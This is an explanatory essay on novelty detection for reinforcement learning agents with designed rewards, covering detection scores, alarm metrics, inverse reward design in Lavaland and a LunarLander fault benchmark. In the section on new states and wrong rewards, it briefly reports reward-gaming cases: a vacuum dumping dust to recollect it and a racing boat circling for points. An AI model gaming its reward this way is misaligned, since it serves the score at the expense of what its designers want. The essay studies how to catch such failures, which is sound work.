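# Detecting novel states and unfamiliar features before a reinforcement learning agent acts on its reward

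## What a novelty detector is asked to do for a designed reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a scoring rule assigns to what happens. Often a person has to write that rule, or train a model to do the scoring, as a stand-in for what the person actually wants. Such a rule is a designed reward (many papers write "proxy reward"), and its author can only have considered certain situations. Novelty detection, or out-of-distribution detection, is a group of methods for noticing when the current situation is unlike those used to build a system. For an agent with a designed reward, the hope is that the detector raises an alarm before the agent acts on a score that no longer reflects what the person wants.

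### States, rewards and what a designer meant

The usual formal description of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probabilities P with which an action leads from one state to the next, and a reward function R. A state describes the situation at one moment, and a feature is one measured property of it, such as speed or terrain type. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions, and the agent looks for one that maximizes R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

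All of this takes R as given, whereas *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. It assumes that the designer is fallible but roughly competent, so she is more likely to write a reward the better the true quality of the behaviour it produces in the environments she had in mind.

A follow-up paper, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), has a plain example: a self-driving car whose reward somebody designed in clear weather. Suppose, to fill in the example, that the reward is a weighted sum, w₁ × progress + w₂ × lane departures + w₃ × ice on the road. In clear weather the ice feature is zero in every state, so the car drives the same way whatever number stands at w₃, and no amount of testing would show the designer that the number is wrong. A zero there might mean that ice does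 not matter. More likely nobody thought about ice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards which lead to similar behaviour in the training environment should count as equally likely, whichever of them the designer happened to write down. The car's reward is then good evidence about progress and lanes and no evidence at all about ice. (In their own gridworld, Lavaland, the missing feature is lava.)

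### Scores and thresholds

A novelty detector consists of a score and a threshold, and detectors differ mostly in how they compute the score. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), the detector learns from ordinary runs and then scores every time step, with higher scores for stronger evidence that something is abnormal. It raises an alarm when the score passes the threshold, which engineers usually set from the scores of ordinary data.

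The simplest score is a feature-range check. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) monitor a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checks whether six measured quantities lie within fixed ranges, such as 0.08 to 3 nautical miles for distance to the runway and 10 degrees either way for roll. Another computes four properties of the image, including brightness, and rejects the image if any falls outside the range learned from training images.

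A density model learns a probability density from training data and scores each input by the negative logarithm of its density. Kernel density estimation, for instance, places a small bump on every training point and adds the bumps up, so an input far from all of them gets a low density and a high score. This method works less well as the number of features grows.

Ensemble disagreement measures novelty by the variance in the predictions of several models, each trained separately to predict the same thing, such as the next state. The models should agree where the training data constrained their predictions and disagree elsewhere.

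Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define it as the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the belief after the observation from the belief before, which is the average of log(belief after / belief before) over all hypotheses, weighted by the belief after. A very rare observation can therefore score zero if every hypothesis made it equally improbable. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, also distinguish novelty from surprise. Something is novel if it hasn't been encountered before and surprising if something else was expected, so a telephone ringing at three in the morning is surprising but not novel.

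A state can be new because one feature has a new value or because familiar values appear in a new combination. In a log of London temperatures with columns for month and degrees, a reading of 45 °C is a marginal novelty, because that value appears nowhere in the temperature column. A reading of 28 °C in January is a joint novelty, because the log has many January rows and many 28 °C rows but none with both. A range check on each column would miss the January reading. A density model over both columns can catch it, but ten features with ten values each make ten billion combinations, and almost any state is new if described in enough detail. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that only the training examples themselves are unambiguously familiar. Whether any other state counts as new depends on where someone sets the threshold.

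### Ignorance and chance

A good novelty score should rise with the agent's ignorance but not with randomness alone. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone might give even odds on both questions, but a dictionary would resolve only the second. Uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, as with the word, is epistemic, and uncertainty that comes from randomness, as with the coin, is aleatoric. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) bases its detector on the observation that epistemic uncertainty tends to be higher where training data are sparse.

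*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that whether more data removes epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from, a condition the usual gloss omits. In Young's construction, every training example comes from place 0, where the labels are coin flips, while the label at place 1 equals a hidden bit. One look at place 1 would reveal the bit completely, but a million more examples from place 0 would reveal nothing about it. Similarly, more dry miles will not show what the clear-weather car's designer thinks about ice, but asking the designer might.

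Young also finds that, under one kind of training, disagreement among the models in an ensemble shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty does not change. Under another kind, the disagreement reflects the models' random starting values, and a training setting controls its size. Agreement in an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that a state is familiar.

### New states and wrong rewards

Every score so far measures some form of unfamiliarity or surprise, but the agent needs to know whether the reward is still a good guide. A reward can remain a good guide in an unfamiliar state and can mislead the agent in a familiar one. The table illustrates this with a robot vacuum cleaner whose reward counts the dust it collects. The dust-dumping cell is an old textbook example that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat, and the other cells are illustrations.

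| | Reward still valid | Reward invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar state** | The living room where the designer tested the machine, with dust on the floor | The same living room, where the machine dumps its dust and collects it again for more reward |
| **New state** | A carpet in a colour the machine has never recorded; collecting dust is still right | A picture in coloured sand that a child has laid out on the floor; collecting it destroys something the owner wants kept |

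A novelty detector separates familiar states from novel ones (the table's rows), but the agent needs to know whether the designed reward is right in a given state (the columns). The new carpet triggers a false alarm. Dumping dust probably triggers no alarm, because a dusty floor is a familiar state. A detector that scores whole sequences might flag the unusual cycle of dumping and collecting, but if the machine learned the trick during training, that cycle would be familiar too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that belongs in the same cell as the dust-dumping case. It circled in place to collect points and never finished the race.

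A policy's training data can include situations its designer did not have in mind. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 training images of runways against the specified landing conditions, found that only about 64% met them, and removed the rest before training. If they had kept the rest, a detector fitted to the full set would have learned to treat those images as normal. Similarly, if a car practised on icy roads with a reward written for dry ones, ice would look familiar to any detector fitted to the practice data. To detect situations the reward was not designed for, the reference data should be the situations the designer considered, which few projects record.

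The effects of the mismatch are easiest to measure in image classification, where labels show which answers are wrong. Guérin and colleagues imagined a perfect novelty detector, one that rejects every unusual image and accepts every ordinary one, and counted how many of a classifier's errors it would catch. Even when the unusual images showed kinds of object the classifier had never learned, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most experiments, all of them on ordinary images. It did worse on altered images and deliberate attacks. Such a detector would also reject correct answers. When the researchers doubled the brightness of a set of test photographs, a classifier still got 80% of them right, so rejecting them all would discard four correct answers for every wrong one.

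These percentages are for classifiers, and it would be a mistake to apply them to rewards. Rewards are, if anything, harder, because at best only the designer knows the right reward for a state nobody considered, and it can't be looked up the way the correct label for a photograph of a cat can.

### Counting alarms

The standard measures are easier to follow with real counts. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) tests a detector on 2,772 runs of a robot-control model, 135 of which failed. The detector predicts failure rather than novelty, but the measures are calculated the same way. The counts below come from the paper's percentages, rounded to whole runs.

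| | Threshold 0.99 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs with an alarm (of 135) | 108 | 130 |
| Failed runs without an alarm | 27 | 5 |
| Successful runs with an alarm (of 2,637) | 53 | 161 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 96% |
| False alarm rate, per run | 2.0% | 6.1% |

The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary cases that raise an alarm, here 53 of 2,637 at the stricter threshold. Any detector can catch more failures by raising more false alarms, so papers often report the false alarm rate at a fixed detection rate of 95%. For this detector, that false alarm rate must lie between 2.0% and 6.1%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and this detector reaches 0.977.

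AUROC is convenient for ranking detectors, but as Nasvytis and colleagues point out, it gives no rule for when to raise an alarm. It also doesn't depend on how rare the bad cases are, which matters a great deal to an operator. At the looser threshold, 130 of 291 alarms are genuine. If only 14 runs had failed and the detection and false-alarm rates had stayed the same, about one alarm in thirteen would be genuine.

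Error rates from different papers can be hard to compare because the papers may define a false positive differently or measure the rate over different units. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) counts ordinary cases as the "positive" class, so a false positive in that survey is a missed anomaly rather than a false alarm. The unit matters because a false alarm rate of 1% per step can produce far more than 1% per episode. If steps were independent, 87% of ordinary 200-step episodes would contain at least one false alarm. Successive steps in a real run resemble each other, which lowers that figure, but the per-step and per-episode rates still differ greatly.

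Detection delay is the number of steps between a change and the first alarm after it. If the road ices over at step 100 and the alarm comes at step 130, the delay is 30. Mittag et al. and Nasvytis et al. treat an episode with no alarm as if the alarm came at the end, so a long average delay can mean that alarms were late or missing.

### After the alarm

The bluntest response to a novel state is to stop. Nasvytis and colleagues halt the run when their detector fires, and suggest that a self-driving car might park at the roadside. Halting suits a vacuum cleaner better than an aircraft, which cannot safely stop in flight.

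The agent can also hand control to a human operator, as *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) proposes for mobile robots, or ask the designer. The designer's answer is especially valuable because it supplies the missing information about the reward. Both options require someone who is available and understands the situation in time.

A third option is to fall back on a separate, more cautious policy. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) argues that a robot must always choose some action, whether or not the detector raises an alarm, and that the fallback can itself be dangerous. For example, a drone that lands whenever its vision becomes unreliable may land on a busy road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) therefore adjusts the drone's flight before anything goes wrong, so that it can always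 reach a safe place to land.

Finally, the agent can give the designed reward less weight. It considers all the rewards the designer might have meant and plans cautiously across them. The car would then avoid ice because some plausible values of w₃ make ice very bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this approach, which needs no threshold. However, an agent that treats every unfamiliar feature as risky will take many pointless detours.

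All four depend on timing. If a mistake becomes irreversible 40 steps after a change, a detector that takes 30 steps to raise an alarm leaves 10 in which to brake, find a human or reach the landing site. Published figures for "early" alarms seldom measure that margin. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) counts a robot monitor's alarm as early if it comes before the shortest time in which the task can succeed, even though the robot may already have dropped the glass. By that definition, the monitor raised its alarm early in 48% of failing episodes on one set of tasks, against 39% for a version that did not keep learning after deployment.

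A detector that compares the predicted next state with the real one can only produce a score after the agent has acted. Ensemble disagreement about the next state can be computed beforehand for each action the agent is considering. If the first step onto new terrain would leave the agent unable to continue, only a score available before the action can help.

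## Lavaland: a robot whose reward says nothing about lava

Inverse reward design gives a robot a warning score before it moves, without a model of which states are ordinary. The robot uses the reward its designer wrote, and the maps she wrote it for, to infer which rewards she might have meant. If these candidate rewards assign different values to a cell, the robot has reason to avoid it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot moves up, down, left or right over dirt, grass and lava towards a target. The designer, Alice, wants the robot to reach the target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She would also want it to avoid lava, but her training maps contain none and she never thinks of it.

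### What Alice's reward reveals

The reward for a path ξ is w·φ(ξ). Here φ(ξ) is a list of counts, such as the number of grass cells on the path, and w holds a weight for each count. Alice writes the weights w̃, while the weights that express what she really wants are w*. In symbols, the assumption that she is fallible but roughly competent is:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

The vector φ̃ holds the average counts on the paths the robot takes in the training map when it follows w̃. The number β describes Alice's skill. At β = 0 she writes rewards at random, and at a very high β she almost always writes the best one available.

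Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability that w is what she wanted:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the robot's belief about w before it learns what Alice wrote. Z(w) sums exp(β w·φ) over the behaviour that each reward she could have written would produce. Without Z(w), the formula would favour any weights that give every path a high reward. Dividing by Z(w) means her choice supports w only if it did better under w than the alternatives would have.

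A small made-up map shows the calculation. The robot can take a detour over eight dirt cells or a short cut over two dirt cells and three grass cells. Alice chooses between two rewards, one leading to each path, and writes the one that leads to the detour. The penalty for a dirt cell is 1, and the robot starts with even odds that the penalty for a grass cell is 4 or 1.

If the penalty for grass is 4, the detour is worth −8 and the short cut −14. With β = 0.5, Alice would choose the detour 95% of the time. If the penalty is 1, the short cut is worth −5 and she would choose the detour only 18% of the time. Her choice of the detour therefore raises the probability that the penalty is 4 from 50% to 84%.

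Now suppose the robot also wonders whether a lava cell is worth −10 or +10. Neither path crosses lava, so both values contain the term 0 × (lava weight), and the 95% and the 18% stay exactly as they were. The same happens on any map without lava. The lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w), so the lava weight drops out of the formula, and the robot's belief about it stays where the prior put it. (This assumes that the prior treats the weights as independent.)

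Everything the robot believes about lava therefore comes from the prior. If the prior held the lava weight close to zero, the robot would have no reason to avoid it. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues submitted their paper to the NIPS conference in 2017, a referee complained that it did not discuss the prior and asked what to do about it. The complaint is fair, because the method's answer on new terrain depends entirely on the prior.

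An agent can have this kind of doubt even about features it saw in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a flight-booking assistant whose designer would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her reward covers price and layovers but omits overnight flights. Nobody notices, because the best flight in training happens to be a $7 daytime nonstop. The training list includes overnight flights, so a novelty detector would treat them as familiar, but the assistant can't tell from the reward how much she minds them.

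A state can also be new without putting its reward in doubt. If the reward weights for dirt and grass are known, the robot can calculate the reward for a cell that is half dirt and half grass, because a linear reward adds the two parts. A density model might flag that cell. Inverse reward design would flag the overnight flight, which is closer to what an agent with a designed reward needs.

### Two sensors that always agreed

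In a second version of Lavaland, two sensors each report the terrain type, and they always agree in training. On the test maps, one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), describes the case where Alice's reward uses only the sensor that reads lava as the target. A robot that takes her reward literally will drive to the lava if it is closer than the real target.

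Let w₁ and w₂ be the rewards for a "target" reading on each sensor. In training, both sensors fire together, so a target cell always gives a reward of w₁ + w₂. Alice could have set (w₁, w₂) to (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5), and the robot would have behaved the same way in training. Her choice is therefore evidence about the sum of the two rewards but not about their difference.

Suppose the robot has learned that the sum is exactly 1, while the difference w₁ − w₂ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. (In the full model the sum would keep a little uncertainty too.) A cell where both sensors fire is then worth exactly 1. For a cell where only the first fires,

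w₁ = ½(w₁ + w₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂) = 0.5 ± 1

If Alice wrote (1, 0), a literal reading gives both cells a value of 1. A cautious robot that scores each cell at two standard deviations below its mean gives the first cell 1 and the second −1.5, so it heads for the first, where the sensors agree.

This is a joint novelty, like 28 °C in January, because each reading is familiar and only the combination is new. The reward is in doubt here because the sensors never disagreed in training. If they had varied independently and Alice had chosen her reward with that in mind, the robot could have learned both weights, and the new combination would have raised no doubt.

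### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Uncertainty about lava is not enough to keep the robot off it, because a robot that maximizes expected reward acts as though the average weights were correct. If the prior is centred on zero, the average lava weight is zero, and the robot will cross lava whenever that shortens its path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a set of weight vectors from the posterior and have the robot choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across that set.

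*Inverse Reward Design* tried two ways of defining the worst case. The robot can find the single sampled weight vector that is worst for the whole path, or it can find the worst vector separately at each step. Suppose a path crosses one lava cell and one swamp cell, both new to the robot, and the robot has sampled two weight vectors.

| | Sample A | Sample B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava cell | −5 | +5 | −5 |
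| Swamp cell | +5 | −5 | −5 |
| Whole path | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judged as a whole, the path is worth 0 under both samples and looks harmless. Judged step by step, it is worth −10.

The per-step rule is more pessimistic than any single sampled reward, because it scores both lava and swamp as terrible even though no one sample does. It nevertheless kept the robot off lava much more reliably than the whole-path rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because the number of samples was limited. The per-step rule needs, for each terrain type, a sample that scores it low, whereas the whole-path rule needs a single sample that scores all of them low.

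The method has no alarm threshold, but the number of samples has a similar effect. If the prior for lava is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the lowest of 10 samples averages about −1.5 and the lowest of 100 about −2.5. With more samples, the robot will therefore accept a longer detour to avoid lava.

Worst-case planning also needs a zero point for reward, and a careless choice can send the robot into lava. Ordinary planning doesn't have this problem, because adding the same amount to every option leaves the best option unchanged. Suppose the robot must choose between a dirt cell worth 0.1 and a lava cell worth either −5 or +5. The worst cases are 0.1 for dirt and −5 for lava, so the robot takes the dirt. If rewards are measured relative to lava instead, lava is worth 0 under every sample and dirt is worth 5.1 or −4.9. The worst cases are then −4.9 for dirt and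 0 for lava, so the robot drives into the lava. The posterior is the same under both encodings, so the inference can't prevent this mistake.

Hadfield-Menell compares three reference points. One sets the value of the starting state to zero under every sample, which makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very unsure. Another uses the average feature counts from training, so an unsure robot falls back on paths like those it took there. The third compares each path with all the others on the map. The training counts worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps and a familiar kind of path usually existed. This advantage might disappear on a map where every route crosses unfamiliar terrain.

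### Results on the test maps

The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, and the map generator favoured layouts in which neighbouring cells match. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. As a rough baseline, a ten-cell path that ignored lava would touch it 40% of the time if lava cells were scattered independently, and less often if they were clumped together, as the generator favoured.

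"Inverse Reward Design" compares a literal robot with two versions of its method, which approximate Z(w) differently. Calculating Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written, so one version uses a finite sample of those rewards. The other treats Alice's reward as if it were β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces, and applies inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for inferring a reward from behaviour.

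In the two simpler tests, the plain lava case and the case of the disagreeing sensors, the robot had a direct indicator for each terrain type, including lava. Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report the rates as bars on a chart, without exact percentages. The chart's scale runs to 40% of runs for these two tests and to 80% for the harder ones described next.

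A designer who never thought of lava would be unlikely to give the robot an indicator for it. In the harder tests, the robot has no such indicator and instead observes 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depends on the cell's terrain. Alice, the designer, wants to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one test, she fits a linear reward to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 sampled cells of these three terrains. Because none of the sampled cells contain lava, the value this reward assigns to lava is arbitrary.

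The robot still avoided lava, with results much like those of the simpler tests. The three known terrains have only three average readings, so training tightly constrains the weights in roughly three directions of the 50-dimensional space and constrains them much less in the others. Lava's average reading almost certainly lies partly along those other directions, where the sampled weights disagree.

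In the other hard test, Alice trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and attaches her rewards to the labels. Every method did much worse. The classifier has no label for lava, so it gives each lava cell one of those three. When a map has several lava cells, the classifier has a fair chance of labeling at least one of them as the target, and the literal robot drives there.

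The classifier also makes the inference harder. The robot's training behaviour now depends on the labels, which are a nonlinear function of the 50 readings. The inference has to find linear weights on the readings that reproduce this behaviour and estimate the uncertainty in those weights. Finding such weights was much easier when Alice's reward was itself linear in the readings. Feeding a detector the output of a trained classifier, as an engineer naturally might, can hide the evidence the detector needs.

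The experiments did not measure false alarms. The test maps contained no harmless new terrain, and a robot that never left its starting cell would have scored perfectly on avoiding lava. The robot also had the whole map before it set out, so it could plan a route around lava. A real robot can do this only if its sensors reach far enough ahead.

### Gold, colours and other limits

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. If a feature was absent from training, the robot's belief about its value stays at the prior, whether the feature is wonderful or terrible, and worst-case planning considers only the terrible possibility. The method can identify which features the designer's reward left open, but not which of them matter.

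Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, measured how much reward this caution loses in a similar gridworld. While the reward was still uncertain, the cautious robot collected much less than one that followed the average weights. On some maps it stayed close to where it started. Liampas calls this "blindness to success". Of the four planning rules he compared, the best subtracted the reward's variance from its average. The others were the same rule with a penalty 100 times as large, and worst-case planning with 10 or 100 samples.

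The method also assumes that some linear reward comes close to what Alice wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it would probably fail if the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values. On their maps, the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Yellow light is red plus green. If we ignore dirt and suppose the robot learns in training that yellow is worth +1 and green −0.2, a linear reward must give red a value of +1.2. The robot would then conclude that lava is better than the target, and it would be confident because no other linear reward fits.

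Mindermann and colleagues found the same kind of error in an experiment. They gave a simulated designer a reward with quadratic terms and ran the inference as though the reward were linear. The posterior narrowed to a small set of rewards, but the agent still chose badly in new environments. Checking for disagreement among the sampled rewards would not have revealed the error. When they allowed quadratic rewards in the inference, the agent did much better.

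Linear rewards are still used, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes them as a common simplification that keeps reward inference tractable and explainable. The simplification is dangerous for a robot that relies on its own uncertainty as a warning, because a model that is too simple can remove that uncertainty while reducing computation.

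The model also simplifies Alice by treating her mistakes as random, so it cannot represent a designer who makes consistent mistakes, such as overrating speed or always testing in good weather.

### Asking the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the posterior to be most useful for asking the designer follow-up questions. Mindermann and colleagues developed that idea with an agent that has the designer choose, from a small set of rewards, the one that works best in the training environment. The agent selects the set for which the designer's choice should provide the most information about the true reward.

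For the flight assistant, the useful question compares a $6 overnight flight with an $8 daytime one, ignoring layovers. Neither is the best flight on the list, so the designer's original reward couldn't be used to tell which she preferred. In simulations, after as few as five questions, asking her to choose from small sets of rewards led to better decisions in new environments than repeatedly asking for the best reward from the full list.

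Mindermann and colleagues note, though, that the robot can't learn about lava from questions about the training environment. If the training map has no lava, every reward in the question produces a lava-free path, so the lava weight doesn't affect the answer, just as it didn't affect Alice's original choice. To learn about lava, the robot has to ask about a map that contains some.

One remedy is to have people design rewards for more varied maps. Hadfield-Menell tested this with real participants, which the original paper did not have. Thirty people adjusted sliders to make a robot follow a given path on five maps, none of which contained every terrain type. They wrote either one reward for all five maps or a separate reward for each. When the rewards were separate, the robot multiplied the five likelihoods to form one posterior.

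Designing separate rewards took less time and led to better behaviour on 100 new maps. Participants also found it easier, with average ratings of 5.49 against 2.35. A study with 60 people and a simulated robot arm gave similar results. Since the participants were copying a path they had been shown, the studies test how well people can express a goal and provide little evidence about whether they would think of lava. The reward for a terrain type missing from all five maps would still have its prior distribution.

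*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) presents a guided procedure for listing what matters in a task before anyone chooses weights. Preference questions then narrow the weights to within a chosen tolerance. A procedure like this might prompt a designer to think of lava.

Liampas's robot instead asks its questions after deployment. It stores the maps it encounters and, once it has a batch, asks a question chosen to be informative across all of them. The designer answers separately for each map. In one experiment, every new batch introduced features that had been zero on all earlier maps. The robot reached near-optimal behaviour after about 40 answers, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start.

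A program that knew the true reward supplied those answers, and a person would find the questions harder. The weight vector also included a weight for each new feature from the start, so the experiment resembles the version of Lavaland with a ready-made lava indicator. The robot collects a batch before it asks questions, so it must cross its first map with lava before the designer has answered any about lava, and only cautious planning can keep it safe there.

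## LunarLander with scrambled sensors: familiar values in unseen combinations

The robot in Lavaland derived its uncertainty from the designer's reward. Most novelty detectors ignore the reward and compare the current state with states from training. The ones that need the least computation check whether each feature lies within its training range. This check would detect lava if lava had its own feature, because that feature would rise above zero for the first time. It misses joint novelty, where every value is familiar but the combination is new.

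In LunarLander, a standard test task for reinforcement learning, a small simulated craft has to land gently on a pad. If a competent policy descends fast at height and slowly near the ground, its training flights contain many fast descents and many low altitudes, but hardly any fast descents at low altitude. A craft dropping fast just above the surface is about to crash, but a range check would not flag it because its speed and altitude are each within the range seen in training.

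### Boxes, ellipses and combinations

A range check on several features accepts every state inside a box, including corners far from any training state. With more features, the corners make up more of the box. If ordinary states filled a ball that touched every side, the ball would take up 79% of the box with two features but 0.25% with ten.

Mahalanobis distance replaces the box with an ellipse that follows the correlations in the training data. For a state x, a training mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, its square is

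d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The formula then becomes

d² = (x₁ + x₂)² / 3.9 + (x₁ − x₂)² / 0.1

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) both pass a range check at plus or minus 3. The squared distance at (2, 2) is 16 / 3.9, or about 4. If the data follow a normal distribution, about 13% of ordinary points lie farther out than that. The squared distance at (2, −2) is 16 / 0.1 = 160, which ordinary data would practically never produce. Programmers sometimes add a small number to the diagonal of Σ to keep the calculation stable, but this shrinks the gap between the two distances. Adding 0.1 cuts the 160 to 53 and hardly changes the 4.

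Correlations only describe pairs of features. Suppose a state has three yes-or-no features, and the training states are 000, 011, 101 and 110, equally often. Every pair of features takes all four combinations equally often, so every covariance is zero. The state 111 is new, but it passes a range check and a check on pairs. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 3, the same as for every training state.

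Kernel density estimation can distinguish 111 from the training states, but only barely when the kernels are wide. Let r be the height of a Gaussian kernel at distance 1 from its centre, as a fraction of its peak. The density is then proportional to 1 + 3r² at each training state and to 3r + r³ at 111. The difference, (1 − r)³, is always positive but shrinks quickly as the kernels widen. At r = 0.1 the density at 111 is 71% lower than at a training state, and at r = 0.6 it is 3% lower.

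Narrow bumps make almost everything look new, though, because the number of combinations grows so fast. Ten features sorted into five bins each give 50 single values, 1,125 pairs of values, 15,000 triples and 9.8 million full combinations. One training state contains 45 pairs and 120 triples but only one full combination, so a million training states could cover at most about a tenth of the full combinations. A designer therefore has to decide how large a combination to check, and the 111 example shows what a check on pairs can miss.

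### What a new combination does to the reward

A linear reward adds up the value of each feature, and this can hide the danger in a new combination. Suppose a car has driven slowly on dry roads, fast on dry roads and slowly on ice, and that the designer's choices have settled the values of these at 0, +2 and −1. The weights for speed and ice are then fixed, and fast driving on ice gets 2 − 1 = +1 with no uncertainty at all. Inverse reward design would show no extra doubt either, because speed and ice varied separately in training. (The two Lavaland sensors always agreed, which is why their disagreement did raise doubt.)

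If the values add up, +1 is right and an alarm about the new combination would be false, but for a car on ice, +1 is badly wrong. One remedy is an interaction term, a third weight on the product speed × ice. That product is zero in all three training situations, so its weight stays at the prior, as the lava weight did. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, fast driving on ice is worth 1 ± 5, so a cautious car slows down.

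However, someone has to think of including the product term. Including every pairwise product doesn't solve this, because ten features have 45 of them. If training left all 45 weights undetermined, each with a prior standard deviation of 1, a state in which all ten features equalled 1 would have an extra standard deviation of 6.7. The car would then treat many harmless combinations as risky.

### Nine faults in a simulated lander

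OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, includes a fault that seems designed to test joint novelty. The benchmark's only worked example so far is LunarLander, whose state has eight features: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, tilt, rate of spin, and a contact flag for each leg. At each step, a trained policy fires one of three engines or does nothing.

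The researchers fitted eight detectors to 30 ordinary flights of up to 500 steps. They then tested the detectors on 20 flights for each of nine faults, with every fault starting at step 166. The AUROC figures below compare each score after the fault with a fault-free score from the same time step.

| Fault | What changes | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random errors in every reading | Windowed statistics | 0.999 |
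| Sensor dropout | Some readings fall to zero | Windowed statistics | 0.998 |
| Shuffled sensors | The time order of some features' readings | Windowed statistics | 0.999 |
| Regime switch | The average and spread of all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 |
| Delayed observations | Readings arrive several steps late | Next-state prediction | 0.697 |
| Stuck engine control | The craft repeats one action | Kernel density | 0.919 |
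| Scaled dynamics | Every movement is larger | Next-state prediction | 0.927 |
| Action-dependent dynamics | Movements are larger only when the main engine fires | Next-state prediction | 0.636 |
| Gradual drift | Movements grow larger over 200 steps | Next-state prediction | 0.869 |

The windowed detector summarizes the last few steps with statistics such as means, variances and slopes. The next-state detector is an ensemble that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It samples many predictions and uses the error of the closest one as its score. Averaged over the nine faults, next-state prediction did best at 0.874, and windowed statistics came second at 0.839. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.649. A running total of deviations, which ought to suit lasting changes, averaged 0.495, no better than guessing.

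All nine faults change the sensors, the controls or the physics. A gentle landing on the pad remains the right goal throughout, so the benchmark tests how well detectors find novelty but not whether they find bad rewards. The field's vocabulary also omits bad rewards. Nasvytis and colleagues divide anomalies in reinforcement learning into sensory ones, which change what the agent observes, and semantic ones, which change how the environment responds to its actions. Neither category covers situations where the designed reward stops matching what the designer wants.

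### What shuffling breaks

For the shuffled-sensor fault, the program picks some of the eight features and rearranges their values across the time steps after step 166. Each feature keeps the same set of values, so a range check raises no more alarms than before. But the combinations are wrong. For example, a recording might show both legs on the ground while the craft is high in the air. An AUROC of 0.999 looks like excellent detection of unfamiliar combinations.

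But shuffling also destroys the time order. If a craft descends through heights of 10, 9, 8 and 7, its height changes by 1 unit per step. If those readings are shuffled into 8, 10, 7 and 9, the average change is 2.3. A detector given only the height readings could catch that. Mittag and colleagues credit the windowed statistics with capturing structure across features as well as over time, but this fault disrupts both, so detecting it doesn't show which one mattered. They also note that Mahalanobis distance, which scores the combination of features directly, did worse than windowed statistics on faults that break correlations.

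A cleaner test would replace the height readings with those from another ordinary flight. Every feature would still change smoothly, and only the match between features would be wrong. Some well-regarded detectors would probably miss this mismatch. The detector by Nasvytis and colleagues computes 794 statistics for each feature separately, scores each feature with its own model and averages the scores. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaces the 794 statistics with two and often does better, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.89 on one pole-balancing test, but it keeps the separate models. In both teams' noise benchmarks, the noise for each feature is drawn independently, so ignoring combinations of features does little to hurt a detector's results.

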